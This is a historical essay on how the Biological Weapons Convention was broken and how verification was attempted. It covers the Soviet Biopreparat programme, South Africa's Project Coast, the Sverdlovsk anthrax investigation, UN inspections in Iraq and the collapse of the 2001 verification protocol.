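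The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. Its new programme was meant to exploit genetic engineering, which had only just been discovered. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to start the programme between 1969 and 1971 and the start itself in about 1972. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) supports the earlier date. It draws on papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on the arms industry. They include a May 1990 memorandum to Mikhail Gorbachev from Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for that industry. Zaikov wrote that civilian organisations had joined the military's biological weapons work in 1971.

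If these dates are right, the Soviet leadership had already chosen to expand the programme when it signed a treaty banning it, and the expansion continued after the treaty came into force. Chayes and Chayes argue that apparent breaches mostly come from ambiguity, incapacity or slow change. This case is hard to reconcile with their view, because the Soviet government had helped to write the text and could have complied by stopping. The case also counts against treating joining as a sign that a state intends to comply.

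It is less certain why the leaders wanted the programme. One explanation is that they did not believe Nixon. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who spent more than a decade interviewing former weapons scientists, think Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

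The United States had encouraged that belief. In the late 1960s it ran a deception campaign falsely implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They say only that it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Wampler suggests that the revelations about the CIA's stock probably contributed too, but these came out in 1975, too late to have caused the original decision.

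Soviet biologists had their own reasons to want a biological weapons programme. Stalin's government had imprisoned many of them and forced genetics to conform to political doctrine, and by the late 1960s Soviet biology was far behind the West. Carus (2014), in *Book Review The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describes how enterprising scientists used the military's interest in biological weapons to get money for the whole field, which Zilinskas calls playing "the military card".

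These explanations have different implications for verification. If the leaders acted mainly because they thought the Americans were still arming, letting Soviet experts inspect the American laboratories and production plant might have removed their main reason to expand. Inspections would have done much less about scientists who wanted laboratories whatever the Americans did. A third possibility is that the leaders saw a chance to get ahead while the Americans disarmed. That fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a low chance of detection makes cheating attractive, but leaders who thought the Americans were still arming could not have been trying to exploit American disarmament.

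The available evidence cannot settle this. According to Zilinskas, the Politburo, the Central Committee and the General Staff made the important decisions, and the Russian government still keeps the files from that time classified. Nearly everyone who has talked about the programme worked on its civilian side, where even senior managers lacked the clearance to know how those decisions were made. They can describe their own laboratories at first hand, but they know only what military colleagues let slip about the leaders' motives.

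### Biopreparat and the men who left it

Much of the new programme operated through Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat managed a secret project, code-named Ferment, to develop new pathogens for weapons through genetic engineering. Other institutes worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the total at nearly 50 institutes and production facilities, plus five military sites. Leitenberg and Zilinskas estimate in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that the programme involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

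The Soviet government would probably have kept its programme secret even without the BWC, so the civilian cover is weak evidence that the treaty carried weight. Soviet secrecy about biological weapons was much older than the treaty. In 1938 Kliment Voroshilov, who ran the armed forces, announced that the country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and germs against an enemy that used them first. Zilinskas writes that Voroshilov's colleagues regarded the remark as a serious indiscretion, because Soviet propaganda presented such weapons as something only capitalist states possessed. The treaty gave the government another reason for secrecy, and perhaps a reason to choose civilian cover.

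Western intelligence agencies suspected a Soviet programme, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but had little idea of its size until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to Hoffman, the British and American ambassadors protested privately to Gorbachev's office in May 1990, and both governments kept the matter quiet, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev while other arms negotiations were under way. Neither took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

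Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States in 1992 after seventeen years at Biopreparat, where he had been deputy director. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes that he gave American officials "their first comprehensive picture" of Biopreparat's activities.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of treaties as models for AI governance, notes that the BWC "failed to detect" the Soviet violation. No body under the treaty had the job of looking for violations, so the Soviet case shows what can happen under a ban without verification. It is much weaker evidence about how well inspectors would have done, or whether the Soviet Union would have agreed to let them in.

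Historians do not accept everything Alibek said. He claimed that the Soviet Union had prepared intercontinental missiles to carry biological agents. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that it never put such a warhead into service, which Carus notes contradicts earlier claims. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also argue that work on a cruise missile for the same purpose began only in the last years of the Cold War. Alibek could easily have been mistaken about missiles, because the Ministry of Defence controlled them and told Biopreparat little about how it planned to use the weapons. His account of Biopreparat's purpose and its institutes' work is much more reliable, because Pasechnik had described the same organisation independently and some scientists who stayed in Russia later published their own accounts.

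Even Leitenberg and Zilinskas could identify only two finished weapons, a small bomb and an aircraft sprayer. Carus finds it hard to believe that such an enormous programme produced so little. It may have produced only those two, or files that nobody outside the Russian government has seen may describe others. Historians would need those files to know whether the treaty at least kept the Soviet Union from deploying biological weapons.

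### What Russia admitted and what it never opened

According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged in January 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an extensive offensive programme in the 1970s and 1980s in breach of the BWC. He then ordered it to stop. Yeltsin had some incentive to discredit the Soviet government he had just replaced, but he was also admitting to a serious violation by a state whose treaty obligations Russia had inherited. His statement agreed with the defectors' accounts, and together they make the Soviet breach one of the best-established in the history of arms control.

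The Russian government later effectively withdrew the admission. Since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have said that the Soviet programme was purely defensive and broke no law. Russia has also kept its main military biological institutes closed, even to the American and British teams that visited other sites in the 1990s. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". Outsiders cannot tell from the historical record whether Russia kept parts of the old programme or whether the closed institutes are doing nothing illegal. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* also describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the Soviet capability Russia dismantled.

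Historians' knowledge of the Soviet period also has large gaps. Carus observes that Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 900-page book contains nothing on the intelligence agencies' laboratories, which presumably worked on assassination, or on the Ministry of Agriculture's work against crops and livestock. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found code names for several other projects but could not discover what the projects were.

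Defectors gave Western governments evidence they could use, and the collapse of the Soviet Union brought to power a president willing to admit the breach. The BWC did not end the programme, but it set a clear standard that let British and American diplomats complain of a broken promise.

### Project Coast in South Africa

South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975. In 1981 its military began a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, under Wouter Basson, an army doctor who also treated the head of government, P. W. Botha. The programme's official purpose was defensive. South African troops were fighting Cuban- and Soviet-backed forces in Angola, and commanders feared a chemical attack.

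The biological side of the project had much less to do with that war. Chandré Gould and Peter Folb describe it in *Project Coast* (2002), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Scientists at Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, a front company near Pretoria, worked on ways to kill individual opponents of apartheid without leaving evidence of murder. They also looked for a way to secretly reduce fertility, which former staff said was meant for black women. Under the general purpose criterion, such work broke the BWC however little material it involved.

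Project Coast came to light because the government changed. F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, removed several senior officers after an internal inquiry in 1992, and the military then wound the project down. American and British diplomats, acting on intelligence, privately pressed the government about it in 1994. The public learned most of the details only after January 1997, when police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing ecstasy and recovered trunks of project documents.

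The documents reached the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which the new democratic government had set up to investigate abuses under apartheid. The commission could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed politically motivated crimes. In June and July 1998 it held hearings on Project Coast, at which several scientists described their work. Officials had asked for closed sessions because they feared the testimony would help other countries build weapons. The commission kept the hearings public but withheld some of the technical papers.

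Basson did not apply for amnesty, and his criminal trial ran from October 1999 to April 2002. Prosecutors accused him of murder, fraud and drug offences, and called about 150 witnesses. Basson was the only defence witness. The judge dismissed the charges of plotting to kill people outside South Africa, and acquitted him of everything else. In 2005 the Constitutional Court held that the dismissed charges could have gone ahead, but prosecutors did not try him again.

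The testimony and documents show that South Africa ran a forbidden programme for about a decade while it was a party to the BWC. The acquittal does not show otherwise, because the court had to decide whether prosecutors had proved one man's crimes beyond reasonable doubt, and breaking the treaty was not among the charges. The evidence does not show why the programme stayed small. South Africa seems never to have built a biological weapon for the battlefield, but it may have lacked the need or the skill, and little suggests that the treaty stopped it.

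### Why the known breaches are a minimum

The Soviet and South African programmes became public because insiders left or governments fell. Iraq's came to light after it lost a war. A secret programme in a stable state that keeps its files closed and its scientists at home could leave historians nothing to find. The number of known breaches is therefore a minimum, and historians cannot estimate the true number from the records because nobody knows what share of secret programmes eventually becomes public. To use two invented rates as an illustration, two known programmes would suggest about four in total if half became public, but about ten if only one in five did.

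Exposure also takes a long time. About seventeen years passed between the start of the new Soviet programme and Pasechnik's defection, and about the same between the start of Project Coast and the public hearings. At that pace, a programme that began in 2010 would still be secret in 2026. The lack of newly discovered programmes in recent years is therefore only weak evidence that states have stopped building them.

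Lists of weapons programmes can omit even those that have been exposed. The Arms Control Association's table of states believed to have had chemical or biological weapons, last reviewed in November 2024, does not include South Africa, although witnesses had described Project Coast in public hearings more than twenty-five years earlier.

Archives also miss cases in which the treaty worked. A secret programme needs laboratories, budgets and staff, any of which may leave a trace, but restraint may leave only a legal adviser's note, or nothing if an official who knows the treaty decides not to suggest a weapon. The American papers do record leaders giving up biological weapons, but those leaders made that decision before the treaty existed.

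A count that included every accusation would be too high, because some accusations are wrong. For about twenty years Libya faced repeated allegations that it had a biological weapons programme, and in 2003 it announced that it would eliminate one. Inspectors later found no evidence to support the allegations.

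## What inspectors and field investigators found

Inspectors eventually got into Libya, but investigators have rarely been able to check biological weapons allegations on site. Their findings have depended heavily on who let them in and on what terms.

### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat or handled sick animals. American agencies said they had inhaled spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory in the city. The Soviet explanation was believable because anthrax had occurred naturally in the region's livestock since before 1917.

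Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had argued against biological weapons in 1969, spent years asking to bring independent scientists to the city. In 1988 two of the Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States instead. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Meselson and three colleagues thought the physicians had made a plausible case but wanted more evidence, which they could not collect until after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports what they found on visits in June 1992 and August 1993.

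Local medical officials told the team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to rebuild the list of victims. The Russian government had a list of 68 dead, which it used to compensate their families. The team compared this list with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews in the homes of victims and survivors. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

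The interviewers also asked where each patient had been in the first week of April. They could establish where 66 of the 77 lived and worked, and 60 of those 66 fell in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along that line for most of Monday 2 April, but in fewer than 2 per cent of readings during the rest of the month. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April, and the first confirmed animal deaths came a day later.

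Five patients lived and worked elsewhere in the city, but had attended army reserve classes at a base next to Compound 19 and gone home each evening. The classes began on 2 April.

Tainted meat makes people ill wherever they eat it, so it would not explain why the victims lined up with the wind, or why spending his days at a particular army base would make a man ill. The dead livestock, which Soviet officials had offered as the source of the outbreak, lay on the same line as the human victims. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) explains that the autopsies also counted against the meat story, because they showed that the dead had inhaled the spores. The map of cases could show where the spores had come from, which the autopsies could not.

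A Russian newspaper article in 1992 objected that an escape from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the laboratory. Meselson and colleagues reply that a cloud widens as it drifts, so it reaches more people even as each of them inhales less. They did not interview anyone inside Compound 19, and they could not explain why no patient was younger than 24. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a later journal article, cites witnesses who put the death toll at about 105 and another source that suggested as many as a thousand. It attributes the accident to staff removing a filter from an exhaust vent and not replacing it.

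Meselson called the study "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. It is very strong evidence of where the spores came from, but much weaker evidence that the Soviet Union broke the BWC. Officials at the laboratory said they had been improving a vaccine, which the treaty allows, and the team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped. Meselson and colleagues wrote that they still did not know what work the compound was doing. The evidence about that work came from defectors and from Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979.

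The team published its findings fifteen years after the outbreak, but only about two years after its first visit. Most of the delay came from waiting for permission.

### Iraq under coercion

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire and required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The resolution also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, and its inspectors did not need an invitation from Iraq. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, sets out the inspectors' rights in its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy any record, interview staff, take samples and photograph sites from the air. Trade sanctions gave Iraq a reason to cooperate.

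None of this authority came from the BWC. Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it had only a signatory's weaker duties when it built its biological weapons. Its programme is therefore weak evidence of how well the BWC restrains full parties.

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) acknowledges that inspectors took a long time to prove this false. Iraq had built its main production plant, Al Hakam, in the desert in 1988 without foreign contractors, and the coalition had not known to bomb it. Iraq now presented it as a civilian plant. Inspectors who visited in September 1991 noticed its isolation, its air defences and the weak economic case for its supposed products. But a laboratory found no trace of weapons agents in their samples, and they assumed that a weapons plant would have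 better safety equipment. They also visited a vaccine factory that Iraq had briefly converted to weapons work, and judged it legitimate.

Foreign intelligence did not help the inspectors much. Governments told them about a number of suspect sites, but none of those they inspected as a result had belonged to the programme. Governments did not name three production sites, including Al Hakam and the vaccine factory.

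UNSCOM had more success when it counted what Iraq had bought. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarises a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, reports that before 1991 Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria. Inspectors found 22 tonnes unused, which left 20 to explain. Iraq said hospitals had used it for diagnosis, but neither the types nor the amounts suited Iraqi hospitals. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* adds that the supporting paperwork was forged. The evidence emerged in March 1995 and persuaded at least two Security Council members, which had begun to press for an end to sanctions, that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

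Inspectors could use this method without catching anyone at work, because Iraq could not undo its imports by cleaning a building before they arrived. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, notes that a review of equipment and growth medium in autumn 1994 had already made UNSCOM more suspicious of Al Hakam.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes the weeks that followed. Iraq threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August, and on 4 August it handed over a supposedly complete declaration that still denied having any weapons. Three days later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Iraq then dropped its deadline and invited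 UNSCOM's chairman back to Baghdad. On 17 August it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, though it later put the number of bombs at 157. It also handed over many documents from a chicken farm, where it said Kamel had hidden them.

Kamel deserves only part of the credit for Iraq's admissions. Iraq had admitted production five weeks before he left, and accounting for the growth medium seems to have forced that admission. Iraq made a larger admission on 17 August, probably because it expected Kamel to talk. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) shows that its chairman first interviewed him five days later, on 22 August.

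Even with these powers, UNSCOM needed more than four years to get an admission. Meselson's team took about half as long once it had access, but it was investigating only one event.

Iraq destroyed Al Hakam under UN supervision in 1996. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq resumed forbidden biological work after 1991, and it suggests that inspections and sanctions together may have deterred Iraq from doing so. Kraatz-Wadsack is more confident that monitoring from 1995 to 1998 had this effect. She helped run the monitoring, so she is not neutral, but her case is reasonable because Iraq had the expertise to start again and later acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to keep substantial prohibited weapons and capabilities. Iraq is therefore one of the better examples of restraint in the history of biological weapons, although this restraint came from a military defeat and sanctions. UNMOVIC's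 *Observations and Lessons Learned* says that the power to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a "blue print" for future inspections.

### The weapons that Iraq no longer had

Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991. The destruction was secret, although Resolution 687 required international supervision, and Iraq could not or would not produce full records. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Kamel gave UNSCOM a similar account, saying that Iraq had destroyed the weapons after inspections began.

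UNSCOM could not confirm this. In findings forwarded to the Security Council with the *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands and Slovenia* (1999), the commission said it had no firm figures for what Iraq had made or destroyed. In August 1998, Iraq had demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had forbidden weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, on the grounds that Iraq controlled the information and had lied for years. That was reasonable, but if Iraq really had destroyed the weapons without keeping records, it had no obvious way to prove it.

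UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, and UN weapons inspectors did not return for almost four years. Western governments came to rely more on informants. One of them, an Iraqi chemical engineer, described seven mobile units for making biological agents, three of which had started production. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the claim to the Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched for the weapons, judged the engineer's reliability "highly questionable". According to the Arms Control Association, the group concluded that Iraq had abandoned its biological programme by 1996. UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate that succeeded UNSCOM, found no forbidden work after 1991. Both findings can be right if Iraq kept its Al Hakam plant as a reserve until the plant was destroyed in 1996.

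The engineer claimed to be an insider, as the Soviet defector Vladimir Pasechnik had been. Western governments could check Pasechnik's account against a second defector's and against what their own experts saw at the Soviet sites, but they had no comparable confirmation of the mobile factories.

UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months, from November 2002 to March 2003. In that time Iraq dug up the remains of many of the bombs it said it had destroyed, bringing the number accounted for to 128 out of 157. UNMOVIC judged that any agent in the other 29 would have decayed. Material accounting had exposed Iraq's lies in 1995, and it was beginning to support Iraq's claims when the invasion ended the inspections.

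### Visits by consent in Russia

Britain and the United States could not impose inspections on the Soviet Union, but after they complained privately in 1990 about what Pasechnik had told them, Mikhail Gorbachev invited their experts to visit. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) is the fullest account. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, was the only person to take part in all the visits to the Soviet Union, Russia, the United States and Britain. The official reports were still classified when he wrote.

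In January 1991 the experts visited four institutes of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme's civilian cover. Their hosts kept them out of some laboratories. At one institute technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them.

Soviet experts visited four American sites in December 1991 and saw the dilapidated remains of the programme Richard Nixon had ended. The Soviet side claimed the United States was keeping the equipment in reserve. Ken Alibek, one of the visitors, wrote in his memoir that the trip convinced him there was no American programme.

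In September 1992 the three governments issued a joint statement meant to set firmer rules for the visits. Russia agreed to let the others visit any non-military biological site at any time, provided they respected commercial secrets. In October 1993 and January 1994 British and American teams visited four sites. At three they found signs of work since 1975 that was consistent with a weapons programme, including large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for equipment to fill weapons. Kelly says the visits supported Pasechnik's account but did not produce a "smoking gun".

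Russia wanted visits in return. Kelly thinks this demand helped to undermine the process, because Britain and the United States were pursuing a specific suspicion, whereas Russia could use equal visits to shift attention to Western companies. He concedes, however, that reciprocal visits kept the process going. The agreement allowed only four sites in each round. Two of the Russian sites shared their grounds with other organisations of concern, and Russia would let the teams inspect those organisations only if they gave up a visit to another site.

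In early 1994 Russian teams visited two Pfizer plants and a government animal disease laboratory in the United States, and the vaccine company Evans Medical in Liverpool. Pfizer, worried about its trade secrets, let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believes that the anger of Pfizer and the American drug industry contributed to the US rejection of a verification protocol for the BWC in 2001. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's argument that fear of exposing secrets obstructs inspections in biology. But Kelly also thinks the visits were unlikely to harm commercial interests, and Evans Medical easily satisfied its visitors with help from government advisers, so the fear may have been a bigger obstacle than any real loss of secrets.

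Military sites were the other problem. The 1992 statement had opened only civilian sites, and Kelly describes Biopreparat as the edge of a military-run programme. The three governments discussed access to military sites in 1994 but made no progress. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their own past programmes, but Russia's account in October fell well short of what they expected. The last step was a letter in April 1996 from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the US Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, who never answered it. Both governments had other business that looked more likely to succeed.

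The visits probably did some good. Russia dismantled equipment at one institute and converted other plants, though Kelly is unsure how much of this the visits caused. One of the institutes was so short of money that it had commercial reasons to change its work. The visitors had better inside sources than UNSCOM ever had, but they had no full Russian declaration to check, and visits under the later rules lasted only two days. They could show that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but not whether Russia had stopped.

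### Investigating an alleged attack

The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The General Assembly gave him this task in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 620 the following year. Any member state can report a suspected attack, and because the Secretary-General decides whether to investigate, no permanent member of the Council can veto the inquiry. But the team needs a state's consent to work on its territory (Rissanen, 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*).

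The mechanism covers only alleged use, not a hidden factory or an accident like the one in Sverdlovsk. In 2001 the United States proposed that the Secretary-General should also be able to send teams to suspicious outbreaks of disease. In 2002 Britain suggested that investigations should cover suspect facilities as well. Rissanen reports that some analysts doubted states would accept such an extension, or agree to investigations without the host's consent.

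Every investigation under the mechanism so far has concerned chemical weapons. Missions between 1984 and 1988 examined their use in the Iran-Iraq War, and others went to Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992. In 2013 a UN team was already in Damascus, at the Syrian government's invitation, when rockets hit the suburb of Ghouta on 21 August. The team confirmed the use of sarin less than four weeks later, although its mandate did not allow it to name the attacker. A biological attack would usually be harder to investigate because symptoms take longer to appear, and by then the outbreak can look natural. Victims of a nerve agent fall ill within minutes, but in Sverdlovsk the first patients fell ill two days after the spores escaped, and others weeks later.

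An earlier accusation shows how badly an investigation can go without good samples. In 1981 the United States accused Soviet-backed forces in Laos and Cambodia of spraying people with toxins. Refugees described a sticky "yellow rain" that made them ill, and an American laboratory reported fungal toxins in a few samples. Meselson and other scientists then found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen that bees had digested and excreted. In Thailand they watched bee swarms produce similar showers. Other laboratories tested many more samples and mostly found no toxins. A UN team could not enter Laos or Cambodia, relied largely on refugee interviews, and reached no firm conclusion. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and a few researchers still defend parts of it, but the physical evidence for it is very weak.

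The samples had often passed through several hands before a scientist saw them, and investigators had collected few comparison samples from places where nobody alleged an attack. More of these would have shown much sooner that the spots were common. UNMOVIC recommends similar precautions after its experience in Iraq, where early samples from Al Hakam had misled inspectors in the opposite direction. These include taking background samples, using more than one laboratory, and storing the material so that scientists can retest it as methods improve.

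The Secretary-General still has no standing team of biological inspectors. The UN keeps a list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated, and some governments pay for training and field exercises. Proficiency testing is voluntary for the biological laboratories on the list, whereas the laboratories that the OPCW uses to confirm chemical attacks must pass regular tests to keep their status.

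## Attempts to build and test a verification system for biology

When Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, it conceded that nobody could verify one in the usual sense. A building of ordinary size could produce a militarily useful amount of agent, using much the same equipment as a vaccine plant. The British draft of 1969 would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate if a state complained of a biological attack, as a partial substitute for inspections. The draft also banned research aimed at making the weapons.

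The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, left both provisions out of the draft it proposed in March 1971. The United States accepted a similar text that August. Nixon's officials had already concluded that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so cheating worried them less, and they saw little reason to delay a treaty over inspections that the Soviet Union would have refused anyway. An unverified ban is reasonable if no government wants the weapon much, but the Soviet leaders did want it, and the treaty gave other governments no way to find that out.

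### VEREX and its 21 measures

In September 1991, a few months after UN inspectors began work in Iraq, the BWC's third review conference asked a group of government experts to study which verification measures might work from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, had no mandate to negotiate. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, and identified 21 possible measures, 12 of which did not require entering a site.

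| Where | Type | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site | Monitoring information | Publications; legislation; data on transfers and production; information shared between states |
| Off-site | Exchanging data | Declarations; notifications |
| Off-site | Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; sensors on the ground |
| Off-site | Inspection from outside | Sampling; observation; auditing |
| On-site | Exchange visits | Visits by agreement between states |
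| On-site | Inspection | Interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination |
| On-site | Continuous monitoring | Instruments; resident staff |

The experts assessed each measure by how much information it would produce and whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work. They also considered its cost, the staff and technology it would need, and the risk to research and commercial secrets. They described the measures' strengths and weaknesses but did not score or rank them.

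The verification methods have clear weaknesses. Satellite images can show a large, isolated building but not what the people inside are growing. Sampling can identify an organism, but that proves little if the site may lawfully hold it. Sampling could also expose a company's production strain, which may be its most valuable secret. Audits and interviews need less equipment, but they depend on inspectors who know the industry well enough to notice a strange answer.

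VEREX concluded that no single measure could reliably tell whether a state was complying. Combining measures could work better, because one can provide information that another lacks. A declaration gives inspectors something to check, an audit shows whether purchases match the declared work, and an interview gives staff a chance to explain a mismatch. Inspectors in Iraq exposed the weapons programme in much this way, by comparing the country's imports of growth medium with its plausible civilian needs.

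Combining measures might help expose hidden programmes. In an invented example, if each of four measures had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden programme, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would succeed 76 per cent of the time. But if each also had a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm at a lawful site, about 19 per cent of lawful sites would trigger at least one false alarm, so a first alarm should again lead only to another check. In practice the failures would probably be related, since a government that forges its purchase records will probably also coach its staff.

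The final report, published in September 1993, said that the measures could increase confidence in compliance to varying degrees. It left open the political question of whether the increase would justify the cost. Supporters of a new agreement took the report as proof that verification was feasible, while the United States still held that the BWC could not be verified effectively. Both could cite the report accurately, because confidence can rise considerably and still fall well short of what would reassure a defence ministry.

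### Trial visits to plants and laboratories

Some governments tested verification measures at real sites. Canada and the Netherlands jointly held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant and reported the results to VEREX in 1993. Britain ran practice inspections at home, including one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and held a joint practice visit with Brazil in 1996. Australia and several European countries ran trials too.

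In most of these exercises, a small team heard a briefing from the managers, toured the site, interviewed staff and checked records against what the managers had said, usually over a few days. The hosts used managed access, which negotiators had developed for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It allows a company to cover equipment or withhold part of a document, but the company is expected to offer the inspectors another way to answer their question.

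Visitors could generally tell whether a plant's size, equipment and records fitted its declared business. They learned much of this by talking to staff and reading the paperwork. Sampling was more contentious, because companies worried about what an outside laboratory might learn from their strains. A vaccine plant can be misused even if nobody there has ever considered it, and visitors could not rule out that a plant had made something else the year before or would do so after they left.

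The governments that ran trials mostly reported that companies had kept their secrets, and Evans Medical's experience with its Russian visitors in 1994 supports this. This is decent evidence that a short, well-prepared visit need not do a firm much harm, though it is weaker for firms that did not volunteer or for visitors from a government that wanted to steal something.

The trials provide much less evidence about detection. A visit to a lawful facility with a cooperative host can show how long an inspection takes and how much it disrupts production, but not how often inspectors would catch a government that was hiding something. To measure that, somebody would have to introduce discrepancies on purpose and count how many the inspectors found, as aviation authorities do when they send testers through airport security with fake weapons. The argument over a verification protocol depended on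 this detection rate, which nobody had measured.

### The draft protocol of 2001

A special conference of the parties in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement, and Tóth chaired this too. Progress was slow. Diplomats put square brackets around words they have not agreed on. In March 1997, a working text on declarations from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) had brackets around a 60-day deadline, the "future Organization" that would receive the declarations, and the word "verification".

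In March 2001 Tóth tried to settle the bracketed passages by circulating a complete compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have created an international organisation with its own inspectors, and it had three main parts.

Each year, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, highest-containment laboratories, vaccine production and some other work with listed agents. The list of agents determined only what a state had to declare and did not narrow the BWC's ban.

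Inspectors would have made short visits to declared sites chosen at random, with about two weeks' notice. If consultations failed to clear up a doubtful declaration, they could also have visited the site in question. The host would have decided how much access to give. The draft limited visits of all kinds to about 120 a year worldwide.

Under the last part, a state that suspected a breach could have asked for an investigation of an alleged attack, a suspicious outbreak or a particular facility. A council of member states would have decided on these requests, and an investigation of a facility would have needed a majority of those voting. No state would have had a veto, which was arguably the draft's most important change from the BWC. Governments and the Security Council would still have decided on any punishment.

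### The American refusal and the replies to it

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not support the draft protocol and that no rewording would fix it. His government believed the protocol would do little to detect or deter cheating, because a state with a secret weapons programme would keep it away from declared sites or hide it within plausible civilian work. It also thought the protocol would expose honest states' commercial secrets and the gaps in their biodefences, and worried that poorer members would use it to attack export controls.

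American drug companies had lobbied against random visits for years, and their anger over the Russian visit to Pfizer added to their opposition. But the United States had already accepted routine inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and both that treaty and the draft allowed managed access. The comparison is imperfect because a biological strain can be easier to steal than a chemical process, but the draft let hosts refuse sampling on routine visits. The trial visits also suggest that the commercial risk was modest.

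The objection about biodefence was stronger. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ production plant from commercially available equipment, to see whether others could do so unnoticed, and had tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet. American officials considered the projects defensive. Declaring them would have revealed to adversaries which threats worried the United States, but outsiders could not easily distinguish secret projects from an offensive programme. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. The reports also gave critics another explanation for the refusal, that the United States did not want to justify this work to anyone.

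European governments and other supporters replied that deterring cheats does not require certainty of catching them. A state that declared a weapons site would risk a visit, while leaving it out would mean making a false declaration that a defector or intelligence service could later expose. A government that now has only a vague suspicion could then complain about a specific omission.

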